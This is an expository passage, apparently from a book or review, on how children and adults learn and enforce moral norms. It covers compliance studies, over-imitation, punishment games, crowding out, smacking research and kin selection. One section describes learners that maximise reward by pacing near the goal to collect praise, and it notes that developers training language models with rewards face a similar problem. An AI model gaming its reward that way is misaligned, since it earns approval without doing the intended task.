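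They divided obedience into two kinds. In *committed compliance*, the child adopts her mother's wishes as her own. She tidies eagerly and moves to the next pile without being asked, or she looks at the forbidden toys, says "no touch" to herself and turns away. In *situational compliance*, she cooperates half-heartedly and only while her mother keeps up the pressure. She stops touching the toys when told to, but soon hovers around the shelf again. Observers watched the recordings in 30-second segments and noted the main kind of behaviour in each. For the forbidden toys, they counted only the segments in which the child was paying attention to the toys. Most of the remaining segments contained some form of disobedience.

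| Age | Forbidden toys: committed | Forbidden toys: situational | Tidying: committed | Tidying: situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 40% | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 22 months | 78% | 9% | 21% | 27% |
| 33 months | 90% | 4% | 21% | 31% |
| 45 months | 85% | 4% | 29% | 32% |

Children clearly found it much easier to leave the toys alone than to tidy up willingly, even when they were nearly four.

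The next step tested internalisation. The mother repeated the ban, gave the child a dull sorting job and went into the next room for eight minutes. After one minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute and left, so the child had just seen an adult break the rule. At the two later ages, the mother also left the child to finish the tidying alone for five minutes.

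Children who had shown more committed compliance with their mothers generally behaved better alone. Of the 24 correlations between committed compliance and conduct when alone, 12 were statistically significant, all of them positive. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations and two negative ones. At 45 months, the correlation between willingly obeying the ban and keeping to it alone was 0.38, so the first accounts for about 14% of the variation in the second. That is respectable for behaviour observed in toddlers, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained.

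Kochanska and Aksan had already reported this pattern in *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance*, where toddlers who shared more happy moments with their mothers showed more committed compliance and had internalised more. They followed the same children to preschool age in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* and found that committed compliance in the toddler years predicted later internalisation, while situational compliance did not.

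Eager obedience at two may turn into conscience at four because a child who often obeys willingly comes to think of herself as good, and then acts accordingly. Kochanska tested this idea in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* by interviewing 74 of the children about themselves at 56 months. The results supported it for boys but not for girls, and only for compliance with prohibitions, so they are weak support for a general theory of how children internalise norms.

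Another possibility is that the two kinds of compliance are steps on the way to self-control. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, which uses data on 1,364 American children, describes a progression from situational compliance to committed compliance and then to full self-regulation. On this view, a toddler who complies half-heartedly is just a bit behind. This fits the figures for the forbidden toys reasonably well, since committed compliance rose while situational compliance fell, but it fits the figures for tidying less well, because both kinds rose.

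Children who tidied willingly were also hardly any more likely than others to obey the ban willingly, and willingness in one task mostly predicted how children behaved when alone in that same task. This counts against the idea that children internalise "what Mother wants" as a whole. Kochanska and Aksan nonetheless describe early conscience as consistent across situations, based on a later study in which children's distress after wrongdoing and their conduct when alone formed two moderately related clusters. However, these clusters accounted for less than half of the variation in each measure.

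### Timid children and bold ones

A child may leave a toy alone because she has accepted the rule or because she is nervous. Kochanska and colleagues measured nervousness by showing children odd masks and letting them explore a room with objects such as a black box covered in spider webs. More fearful children showed more committed compliance with the ban on touching the toys, but not with the request to tidy up. Fear may help children accept prohibitions. However, the observers counted a child as committed if she looked at the toys and didn't try to touch them, and a timid child in a strange room might do that without having accepted the rule.

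Guilt is even harder to observe. Kochanska and Aksan describe a procedure in which a child is asked to be careful with an object supposedly very dear to the experimenter. The researchers have rigged it, and it falls apart in the child's hands. For the next minute they watch for signs such as looking away, tensing up and apologising. Then the experimenter returns with an intact copy and reassures the child. Fearful toddlers showed more of these signs, and so did children whose mothers relied less on power assertion. Each factor separately predicted later guilt, even after accounting for earlier guilt. The researchers didn't try to tell guilt from shame, because children this young tend to show a mixture of bad feelings.

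Temperament also seems to affect which kind of upbringing works. Gentle discipline predicted how well fearful children behaved when alone, but it predicted little for fearless children, perhaps because a mild telling-off didn't bother them. For them, a warm and secure relationship with the mother was the better predictor. Kochanska and Aksan report finding this pattern repeatedly at different ages. They suggest that fearless children adopt their mother's rules because they like cooperating with her. If so, Hoffman's route through discomfort is only one way children internalise norms.

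The harm that power assertion does also depends on the child's relationship with the parent. In 2019 Kochanska, Boldt and Goffin reviewed later studies in which a parent's use of power predicted bad outcomes mainly when the child had been insecurely attached to that parent as an infant. This fits Grusec and Goodnow's account well, because a child who trusts her father is more likely to think that a sharp "no" is for her own good or someone else's.

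### Copying, correcting and the norm that wasn't there

Parents don't explain most of what children learn from them. Children copy a great deal, sometimes including actions that serve no purpose. In an experiment that Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten published in 2005, an adult poked a stick into the top of a puzzle box, which did nothing, and then used the stick to get a reward out through another opening. When the box was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, young chimpanzees skipped it, but three- and four-year-old children still copied it. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*.

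In a 2013 experiment by Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy, children copied an adult's unnecessary step and objected when a puppet left it out. They objected more often when the adult had presented the whole sequence as a game with its own name than when she had presented it as a way to get a result. The children seem to have thought that the step was part of how one plays the game. Derek Lyons and colleagues had argued in 2007 that children over-imitate, or copy unnecessary steps, because they assume that whatever an adult does deliberately must be necessary. Children in their study copied silly, unnecessary steps even after being taught to point them out. But a mistake about cause and effect would not explain why children in the 2013 experiment objected more often when the sequence was presented as a game.

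However, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported in 2015 that young children among the Aka, forest foragers in Central Africa, over-imitated very little. Over-imitation may therefore depend partly on how the adults around a child usually teach.

Children's objections are more direct evidence that they have picked up a norm. In 2008, Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple games. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. For comparison, the puppet made the same movement in a setting where it wasn't a mistake. The children had no stake in the outcome and nobody had asked them to correct the puppet, but both age groups protested or tried to teach it more often when the movement broke the rules. The three-year-olds were more explicit.

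Three-year-olds will also enforce norms that don't exist. In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, children watched an adult perform a single action with some objects, without any hint that this was the correct way to use them. When a puppet then did something different, many of the children objected, as if it had broken a rule. The researchers called children of this age "promiscuous" in seeing norms, which seems fair.

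These experiments mostly tested Western children in laboratories, where an adult who shows a child something is usually teaching. In 2022, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues reported on 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, who learned a sorting game and then watched another child apparently play it wrongly. In every society, the watching children stepped in more often when the other child broke the rules, though how often and how they did so varied. But sorting blocks wrongly doesn't hurt anyone, so the experiments are good evidence that children readily pick up conventions by watching, and much weaker evidence that they learn *moral* norms this way.

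Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, distinguishes between learning *from* other people and learning *about* them. A child learns from other people when she acquires something they already have, because they have it. She learns about them when they are just part of the world she is studying. Reading aloud is an example of the first, since nobody could learn it by listening to people who can't read. Recognising faces is an example of the second, since children learn it by looking at faces, whether or not the people they look at are good at recognising anyone.

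Heyes applies this to Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders. Children learn from the adults if the adults tell them to bow and explain that it shows respect, but children who only watch, and work out by trial and error who bows to whom, learn mostly about the adults. The children who only watch could learn just as much from people who bowed only to get what they wanted.

Children can also learn a norm from people who aren't trying to teach it. A child might bow to a tall classmate and see the adults look puzzled, then bow to her grandmother and see them smile. If the adults react this way because they accept the norm, it "leaks" out of them, as Heyes puts it, and the child picks it up. A parent who winces at an unkind joke may be teaching morality in the same way.

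Schmidt's three-year-olds are a strange case on this view, because they cannot have learned the norm from the adult, who had none to pass on. They learned about one action and added the "ought" themselves. A child who does this will often be right, since much of what adults do follows norms, but she will sometimes mistake a habit for a rule.

### When adults preach one thing and practise another

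Parents often tell children to do things that they don't do themselves. In 1970, James Bryan and Nancy Walbek tested the effect of this with a game in which children won prizes and could give some of their winnings to charity. The children first watched an adult play. Some adults gave and others kept everything, and some in each group praised generosity while others praised selfishness. The adult's actions affected how much the children gave, but what the adult said made little difference. In a similar experiment in 1975, Philippe Rushton found that the adult's example still had an effect two months later.

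The preaching in these experiments was a few general remarks from a stranger, so the results don't show that explanation is useless. Hoffman was thinking of a parent who explains after the child has harmed someone, with the victim present, and who does this repeatedly over the years. When the adult praises giving but keeps all the winnings, the children also get conflicting messages about what people do in that situation. It's reasonable for them to go by what the adult did, since only that affected how much the adult kept.

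The adults were also acting, because the experimenters had told them how much to give. A child could therefore pick up generous behaviour from someone who didn't care about the charity. Counting her donations can't show whether she gives out of generosity.

### Does upbringing cause the difference?

Most of the evidence on induction and power assertion comes from observing families rather than from experiments, so it is hard to tell what causes what. A child's defiance may lead her mother to shout, for example. Kochanska and Aksan adjusted for children's defiance and still found that power assertion predicted worse conduct, but researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. The families Kochanska and Aksan studied were also volunteers. In the 2001 study, 97% of the mothers were white and all the families came from eastern Iowa.

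Parents give their children genes as well as lessons. If a calm mother disciplines gently and has a calm child, her genes may explain both. To separate the two influences, researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer of their genes. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin did this in 2006 with ratings of how kind and helpful thousands of British twins were. Genetic differences accounted for about a third of the variation at age two and about 60% at age seven. The part explained by the twins' shared home fell from nearly half to almost nothing.

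These figures concern only the differences between children, so they don't show that upbringing matters little. If nearly all parents teach their children not to hit, the teaching could have a large effect on every child and still explain none of the differences. The method also attributes to the shared home only what makes twins alike. If a father's explanation persuades one twin but bores the other, the method doesn't count this as an effect of the shared home.

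Experiments avoid the problem of genes because researchers assign treatments at random. In one that Ross Parke published in 1969, young boys heard a loud buzzer when they reached for certain toys. Some also heard a reason not to touch them. Those boys were better at resisting the toys when Parke left them by themselves. This is causal evidence that explanation helps, though the experiment tested its effect over minutes rather than years.

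Trials of parenting courses cover longer periods. One well-known course, The Incredible Years, teaches parents to play with their children, praise them and set limits calmly. Ankie Menting and colleagues combined 50 studies of it in 2013. On average, the course reduced disruptive behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect, and increased kind and helpful behaviour by slightly less. So changing how parents behave can change how children behave. But the course teaches several things at once, so nobody can tell from these trials how much the explanations contributed. Parents who have just spent weeks on a course may also be inclined to see an improvement. And children can behave better at home without having internalised a norm. Testing for that would require something like Kochanska's experiment, in which children were left alone for eight minutes.

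Schools have tried to teach character directly. In 2010 the research arm of the US Department of Education reported on a trial of seven programmes for doing this in 84 primary schools. Researchers assigned the schools at random either to adopt one programme or to carry on as usual, and followed the pupils from third to fifth grade, roughly ages eight to eleven. They measured about 20 outcomes, including helpfulness, aggression, schoolwork and the atmosphere at the school, and found that on average the programmes made no difference.

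Two reviews of school programmes in social and emotional skills are more encouraging. Joseph Durlak and colleagues pooled 213 programmes in 2011, and Christina Cipriano and colleagues pooled 424 studies in 2023. Both found that pupils who took part behaved better and got better marks. But many of the studies they pooled were smaller than the 2010 trial or did not assign schools at random, and many of the programmes taught skills such as recognising emotions or calming down, which a child can use for good or ill. The 2010 trial deserves more weight on the narrower question of whether a school can make children more moral by adopting a character programme.

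The trial doesn't show that moral teaching has no effect. Teachers in the comparison schools were already running plenty of activities to build character, and the pupils in both groups had already had eight years of family life. The trial tested only whether one more programme made a difference to such children, which is much less than their parents had been trying to do since they were toddlers.

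## What do reward and punishment by other people achieve?

People other than parents and teachers also react when someone breaks a norm. Friends stop inviting a man who never buys a round, and strangers glare at a woman who jumps the queue. Economists have studied such sanctions mainly with games played for real money, because in a game they can set exactly how much it costs to cooperate, cheat or punish.

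### Paying to punish a free-rider

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment with a *public goods game*. Four anonymous players each get 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a common project. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 units to each of the four players, including any who contributed nothing. A contributed unit is therefore worth 1.6 units to the group, but its contributor gets only 0.4 back.

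Once the players have seen one another's contributions, they can punish. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 unit and takes 3 units from the target. The sums work out like this:

| What the players do | One player earns | The other three earn | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 each | 80 |
| Everybody contributes 20 | 32 | 32 each | 128 |
| One player contributes nothing | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
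| The same, and the others spend four points on him | 32 | 68 between them | 100 |

The lone free-rider gains 12 units by cheating, and four punishment points cancel that gain. The punishers spend 4 units and get nothing back, and the group ends up 16 units poorer than if they had not punished him. (Researchers still use these stakes, for instance in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of 182 male volunteers from a German university.) Players who cared only about money would never punish, and since they would expect no punishment, they would never contribute either.

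Fehr and Gächter also reshuffled the groups after every round, so that no two players met twice. If a free-rider contributes more after a fine, only people the punisher will not meet again benefit from it. Fehr calls such punishment "altruistic" because it benefits third parties (Elster 2005), regardless of how the punisher feels. Players said that free-riders made them angry, and Fehr and Gächter concluded that this anger made them pay to punish.

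People punished a lot, and this raised contributions. Sigmund, in *Punish or perish?*, reports that players contributed slightly more than half of their money on average when they could not punish and close to 60% when they could. This small gap widened as the game went on. By the sixth and last round, 59% of players contributed nothing when they could not punish, while 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 units when they could. An earlier study by the same pair, Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had found that players punished free-riders more heavily the further they fell below their group's standard.

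It is less clear whether punishment makes people richer. Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because fines destroy money. But six rounds may be too few for punishment to pay off. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton let groups play for 50 rounds, and the groups that could punish ended up better off. By then the threat of punishment was usually enough, so people rarely carried it out.

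### Punishment by bystanders

The players in this game had a grievance because the free-rider had cost each of them money. *Third-party punishment* is punishment by someone the breach did not harm. It matters more for norms, because a norm is supposed to concern the whole group.

In 2004, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether bystanders would punish unfair sharing. One player had 100 units and could share them with a second player, who had none. A bystander with 50 units watched and could pay to reduce the first player's earnings. Almost two thirds of bystanders punished unequal splits, and they spent more when the split was stingier. Victims who could punish did so more severely than bystanders.

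The participants were students in Zurich, who may not be typical of people elsewhere. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, therefore took a similar game to 15 populations, including Siberian hunters, Kenyan herders and people in rural Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage. The bystander got half as much and could give up a fifth of it to fine the first player 30% of the stake. If the stake was $100 and the first player kept $90, a bystander who punished him would leave him with $60 and herself with $40 instead of $50.

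In every population, more bystanders punished as the split became less equal. When the first player gave nothing, two thirds of bystanders overall paid to punish him. The share was about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. A bystander's population accounted for 38% of the variation in how readily she punished, and adding her sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised this only to 41%. It looks as if people learn from their community how much unfairness to put up with.

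The populations that punished more also tended to share more in a game without punishment. Henrich and colleagues had predicted this, because in their theory punishment protects norms of generosity from selfish people, and a taste for generosity then develops alongside it. But the correlation could also arise because generous people are more offended by meanness and so punish it more.

A more serious problem is that the bystanders in these 15 populations decided before they knew what the first player had done. They said what they would do about each possible split, and the researchers then applied the relevant answer. In 2013 Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough ran an experiment that avoided this and some other possible distortions. Victims of unfairness punished the unfair player, but witnesses did not. The witnesses felt more envy of the player's winnings than moral anger.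 In a second experiment, people seemed bad at predicting how they would feel about unfairness to a stranger. So bystanders are probably less willing to pay to punish unfairness than the early experiments suggested.

Children will also give up sweets to punish selfishness. Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken reported in 2015 on five- and six-year-olds who could veto the way one absent child had divided sweets with another. Six-year-olds vetoed selfish divisions more often than equal ones, even when they had to give up some of their own sweets to do so, though this deterred some of them. Five-year-olds did not make the distinction. Heyes lists this behaviour among the early achievements that make norm psychology look innate, although six-year-olds have already had years of lessons about sharing.

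### Enforcing bad norms

People sometimes punish others who are not selfish. Henrich and colleagues also used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player offers another a share of the money and the second can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In 6 of the 14 populations outside universities, some people refused offers of more than half, and refusals became more common as offers increased. In two of these populations, about half of the people or more refused an offer of the entire sum.

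Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found something similar in 2008, when they ran the public goods game with students in 16 cities. People punished free-riders everywhere. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also spent heavily on punishing players who had contributed as much as they had or more, which the researchers called *antisocial punishment*. It may be revenge by free-riders who suspect generous players of punishing them, or dislike of people who make everyone else look bad. In either case, it reduces cooperation. When players could punish, average contributions were 18 units out of 20 in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. With one group of students per city, though, the results are weak evidence about any particular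 country.

In their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in theory that punishment can sustain any behaviour, so it cannot be relied on to support good behaviour.

Imagine a village of ten farmers where custom demands that everybody burn five sacks of grain a year. If a farmer refuses, each of his nine neighbours destroys one sack of his. He would save five sacks and lose nine, so he burns the five. More generally, if there are *n* people, obeying the custom costs each of them *c*, and each neighbour takes *p* from anyone who disobeys, then obeying pays whenever

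(*n* − 1) × *p* > *c*.

This formula does not include the custom's benefit to the village, so the sum is the same whether the custom is digging a well or burning grain.

Punishing also burdens the neighbours who do it, which leaves the question of why they bother. Boyd and Richerson's answer was that people also punish those who fail to punish. If the penalty for not punishing exceeds the trouble it saves, nobody has a reason to stop punishing.

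Sigmund is not convinced that people behave like this, and says experiments have failed to find evidence that they punish non-punishers. Without such second-order punishment, a farmer who obeys the custom but leaves the punishing to others does slightly better than neighbours who punish. If others copy him, there will eventually be too few punishers to deter anyone. The theory also explains only how a custom survives once nearly everybody follows it. In a village where everyone else refuses to follow the custom, a single punisher would exhaust himself fining people without changing their behaviour.

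Still, the part about bad norms has held up in the laboratory. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports an experiment with a public goods game altered so that contributions made the whole group poorer, and the sensible choice was for everyone to keep their money. Yet groups contributed more when their members could punish each other, and lost more as a result. In a follow-up experiment, most people thought that contributing nothing was socially inappropriate even in this version of the game. Participants had presumably brought a rule from ordinary life, where contributing to a shared fund is usually good, and punishment then enforced the rule where it did harm.

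Prejudice can also redirect punishment. *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* compares groups whose members shared an academic background with groups split between two. In the uniform groups, people punished free-riders, which kept contributions up. In the mixed groups, people also punished members from the other background more, whatever they had contributed. Punishment then stopped keeping contributions up, since people who are fined even when they contribute have less reason to do so.

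### Enforcement outside the laboratory

In these games, researchers give every player a cheap, safe way to punish others. People have fewer such options in daily life, where someone who tells off a stranger may get punched.

In a 2012 study, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis tested how passengers in a busy Athens underground station react when someone breaks a norm. Actors dropped litter in front of other passengers or blocked the side of the escalator where people walk. In 300 trials, only 35 passengers objected, most of them on the escalator, where the actor was in their way. Most of those who stayed silent over the litter presumably disapproved of it, but they were not willing to go to even the small trouble of saying so.

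People do more about breaches of norms when they know each other. In a 2020 study by Catherine Molho and colleagues, 257 people in the Netherlands reported about 1,500 breaches as they encountered them in daily life. They confronted some of the offenders, especially when they were the victims themselves, but they also gossiped about them and avoided them. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found in 2005 that the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in the Kalahari, enforced norms largely through criticism, mockery and complaint. Such sanctions burden the people who impose them less than the games suggest, and people often share the burden by complaining as a group.

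Sigmund describes an experiment in which players could give money to one another between rounds of a public goods game, knowing how each had behaved. Refusing to help a free-rider punishes him and saves the punisher money. When players had this option as well as fines, they imposed fewer fines, aimed them more accurately at free-riders, and contributed more than when they had only fines.

The best evidence that the games reflect behavior outside the experiments comes from Ethiopia. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2010 on 49 groups that managed their own patches of forest. In groups where more members cooperated in a game if others did, the forests were healthier and members spent more time patrolling for illegal logging. The patrollers gave up their own time to enforce rules, but they knew each other and had a forest to lose, unlike players who fine strangers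 they will never meet again.

### Praise as pay and praise as a message

Sanctions can teach as well as deter, but psychologists disagree about how. The older view is that they work by conditioning. People repeat what brings pleasant results and drop what brings unpleasant ones, as rats do, and other people's approval and disapproval are among those results. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is a recent defence of this view. Learning from a scolding is much less dangerous than learning by eating a poisonous mushroom. A scolding also comes at once, whereas a farmer whose crop fails may never find out whether the cause was his technique, the seed or the weather. But a learner who responds to approval can be misled by whoever gives it. The paper acknowledges that the process needs people whose interests are at least partly aligned, as a father's usually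 are with his son's.

The rival view is that rewards and punishments are messages. When parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet, they may hope he will think "that must be the right place" rather than "that's how I get sweets". Either thought would lead him to use the toilet again, so his behaviour won't show which one he had. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues found a task in which the two ways of thinking lead to different behaviour.

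Participants trained a cartoon dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each step they could give it a treat, praise it, do nothing, scold it or give it a mild shock. Now suppose that the owner praises every step forward along the path, ignores steps back, and gives a treat at the door. Count praise as 0.5 and the treat as 1, and suppose that the dog values a reward one step away at 90% of its full worth, a reward two steps away at 81%, and so on. When it is next to the house, going in is worth 1. But the dog could also step back, walk forward again for praise, and repeat this for ever. That plan is worth

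0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + 0.9⁵ × 0.5 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.4.

A dog that wants as much reward as possible will therefore pace up and down outside the house. It has correctly worked out how to earn the most reward from its owner. A dog that instead takes praise to mean "that was the right step" will go in. It considers the routes its owner might have in mind, and after each response it shifts its belief towards the routes that would explain that response.

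In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave rewards that a dog could have exploited by going round in circles. People could easily prevent this by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by punishing steps back severely enough. Many participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, but about as many rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking the wrong way. In a later experiment, the dog did the task perfectly for seven days in a row, and participants gradually became less generous but never stopped rewarding the steps along the way.

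Ho and colleagues then let 180 people train learning programs. Some programs treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted, and others were standard reward-maximising learners. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they succeeded in teaching only the first kind to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners stayed on the path and kept receiving praise, and their trainers did not cut the rewards over ten game days. Simulated trainers who rewarded only a correct arrival taught the task to all of these learners, so it was not too hard for them. The results were much the same when the cartoon showed a child instead of a dog.

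This is good evidence about how people teach and only indirect evidence about how they learn. No child took part. It does suggest that adults expect learners to look for the meaning behind a reward, and a child who did so would get more out of her parents' haphazard praise than one who counted sweets. (Developers who train language models with rewards face a version of the same problem.)

Punishment seems to carry messages too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it sent the same message. A frown, for example, does nothing to the offender except show him that someone disapproves. The kind of punishment may also change the message. Mott and Solomon, in *Undoing harm*, found that people expect punishments that make the offender repair what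 he did to improve him more than punishments that hurt him. Both studies tested what people expect, which could differ from what works.

If sanctions are messages, then the father who made the boy in the sandpit give the bucket back was explaining and sanctioning at the same time, and Hoffman's contrast between induction and power assertion is less sharp than it looks. A child can learn from a sanction that she did something wrong, but she can't easily learn why. If her parents smack her for running into the road, she may think they object to running.

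### Fines and prizes that backfire

Punishment can also convey the wrong message. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents roughly doubled. It remained high after the centres dropped the fine about three months later.

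Gneezy and Rustichini published this study in 2000 under the title *A Fine Is a Price*. Before the fine, parents may have hurried because they felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting. Afterwards they could think of lateness as a service and pay for it. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known how seriously the centres took lateness, and took the $3 fine as a sign that it was not very serious. On the first explanation the fine weakened a moral motive, and on the second it only corrected a belief. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covered only ten day-care centres in one city, which is little evidence for such a famous result. Nor does it show that fines fail in general, since a fine of $100 would surely have made parents arrive on time.

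A 2003 experiment by Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach supports the idea that the message matters. One player could send money to another. The experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. In some games, the sender could threaten a fine if he got back less than he asked for. Recipients returned about 41% of the tripled money when no fine was possible, but only about 30% when the sender threatened one. They returned the most, about 48%, when the sender could have threatened a fine and chose not to. The fine was the same whether or not the sender threatened it, so recipients seem to have responded to what that choice revealed about the sender.

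Rewards can have the same effect on small children. Warneken and Tomasello reported in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had been given a toy for helping an adult pick things up went on to help less than those who had been given praise or nothing. This suggests that the toddlers first helped because they wanted to, then came to see helping as a way to get toys. The sample was small and the later test took place during the same visit, so the study is weak evidence of any lasting effect. In 2016 Julia Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello found a similar effect among three-year-olds, who shared less after being rewarded for sharing.

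Psychologists have argued for decades about how common such *crowding out* is. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments and found that people who expected a prize for doing something interesting were less inclined to do it later without one. Praise did not reduce this inclination and often increased it, although less clearly for children. Critics, notably Judy Cameron and David Pierce, thought that rewards reduced motivation only when given in particular ways. Most of these experiments used puzzles and drawing, which people do for enjoyment, so they are weaker evidence about moral motives.

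Blood donation is closer to morality. The British social scientist Richard Titmuss warned in 1970 that paying donors would drive out people who gave from a sense of duty. But when Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed the field evidence in 2013, they found that nearly all the incentives tested, such as gift cards and days off work, had brought in more donors. The incentives may still have weakened donors' sense of duty, but the harm would show only if the incentives stopped and the donors didn't come back.

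### Does smacking make children behave worse?

Researchers have studied physical punishment more than any other sanction in children, and they disagree mainly about whether it causes the problems associated with it. In 2016 Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor combined studies of about 160,000 children and found that those whose parents smacked them had more problems of many kinds, including aggression, and were less likely to have internalised moral standards. The associations were mostly small, and none of the average effects pointed to a benefit.

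Robert Larzelere and other critics reply that, as with power assertion in general, the child's behaviour may be the cause. When researchers adjust for how the children behaved at the start, the association shrinks, in some analyses to almost nothing. Larzelere also notes that the same statistical methods can make time-outs and even psychotherapy look harmful, because parents turn to them when a child is in trouble. This is a strong objection to inferring cause from the correlations alone.

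In 2021, Anja Heilmann and colleagues reviewed 69 studies that had followed children over time, and concluded that physical punishment predicted increasing behaviour problems. The same year, Alexandra Burt and colleagues compared identical twins and found that the twin whom the parents treated more harshly tended to be more antisocial. Genes can't explain that difference, but the more antisocial twin may have provoked the harsher treatment.

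There are few experiments on smacking, for ethical reasons. In small clinical trials in the 1980s, Mark Roberts and colleagues worked with defiant young children who kept leaving the time-out chair. Smacking made them stay, but so did briefly putting them in a room with a barrier across the door. So smacking can produce immediate obedience, but there is no sign that it does so better than a milder method.

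The effect of smacking also seems to depend on what it means to the child. In a 2005 study of families in six countries, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues found that physical discipline was associated with more aggression in every country, but less strongly where it was common. A child who sees all her friends get smacked may take it as ordinary parenting and not as a sign that her mother dislikes her. The evidence that smacking causes lasting harm is suggestive, and the average effect is probably small. There is almost no evidence that smacking improves a child's conscience, though parents who smack usually hope it will.

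### When the punishing stops

Some of Fehr and Gächter's participants played the six rounds with punishment before the rounds without it. They contributed a lot until the experimenters removed the punishment, then contributions dropped at once and kept falling. The players had learned that free-riding would cost them money, and they went back to it when it no longer did. Six rounds with strangers are very different from a childhood, but the result is what one would expect from people who comply only because of sanctions.

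For many purposes that kind of compliance is enough. A tax office can collect taxes from people who dislike paying them, and a man who behaves well out of fear of his neighbours does no damage while they are around. Enforcement also protects people who care about a norm from those who would exploit them. In the games without punishment, many players started out generous but stopped after a few rounds of watching others free-ride.

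But sanctions need people to enforce them. The players who paid to fine strangers had nothing to gain, and nobody threatened to fine them if they didn't. If Sigmund is right that people seldom punish non-punishers, then punishment depends on people who care about the norm, or at least get angry when others break it. Sanctions can make many others comply but can't replace these people, which may be one reason why evolution would have favoured a capacity to internalise norms.

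People also can't reward or punish what they don't see. In a study published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other places in 40 countries, and counted how many of the people at the counter contacted the owner. Someone who returns a wallet only for fear of getting caught should be more tempted to keep one with more money in it, unless she thinks its owner will look harder for it. In nearly every country, people were more likely to return wallets with money than wallets without, and the presence of cameras or colleagues made no clear difference. They were also more likely to return a wallet if it held a key, which was valuable only to the owner.

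## Which moral motives are people born with?

People who return a lost wallet because it holds a key presumably care about its owner. Biologists long found such concern puzzling, because if animals that keep food for themselves leave more offspring than animals that share it, sharing should die out. From the 1960s on, they worked out several ways sharing could spread.

### How helping could spread

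A gene that disposes people to help their relatives can spread even if the helpers lose by it, because relatives often carry the same gene. The British biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that such a gene will spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. The *r* stands for relatedness, the chance that the two share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. For full sisters it is 1/2. Suppose a woman gives her sister food, and as a result has one child fewer while her sister has three more. Then *r* × *b* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she loses, so the gene for helping gains more copies through the sister's children than it loses through the helper's. For a half-sister *r* × *b* would be 0.75 and for a first cousin 0.375, both less than 1,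 so the gene would not spread. Biologists call the spread of genes through help to relatives *kin selection*.

Helping people outside the family can also benefit the helper if those people return the favour, as the American biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Take the same favour, in which the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3, and let *p* be the chance that the recipient later returns a favour of equal value. The helper gains on average when 3*p* is more than 1, so more than one favour in three must be returned. Long-term neighbours can expect returns that often, unlike travellers who meet only once.

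People also choose whom to hunt, trade and have children with. A generous man may attract better partners even if the people he helped never repay him, and if they talk about him, his reputation reaches people he has never met. Groups can also select among their members. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thought that majorities in early human bands united against bullies and imposed rules on everyone. People with a conscience would have got into less trouble and left more descendants.

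All this explains why a motive might have spread, but not what people want when they act on it. People like sugar because their ancestors did better if they sought out ripe fruit, but nobody eats cake for that reason. A mother who gets up at night for her baby wants the baby to be all right. She isn't calculating how closely they are related, and adoptive parents get up too. Her concern for the child can be sincere even if it evolved because it helped to spread genes.

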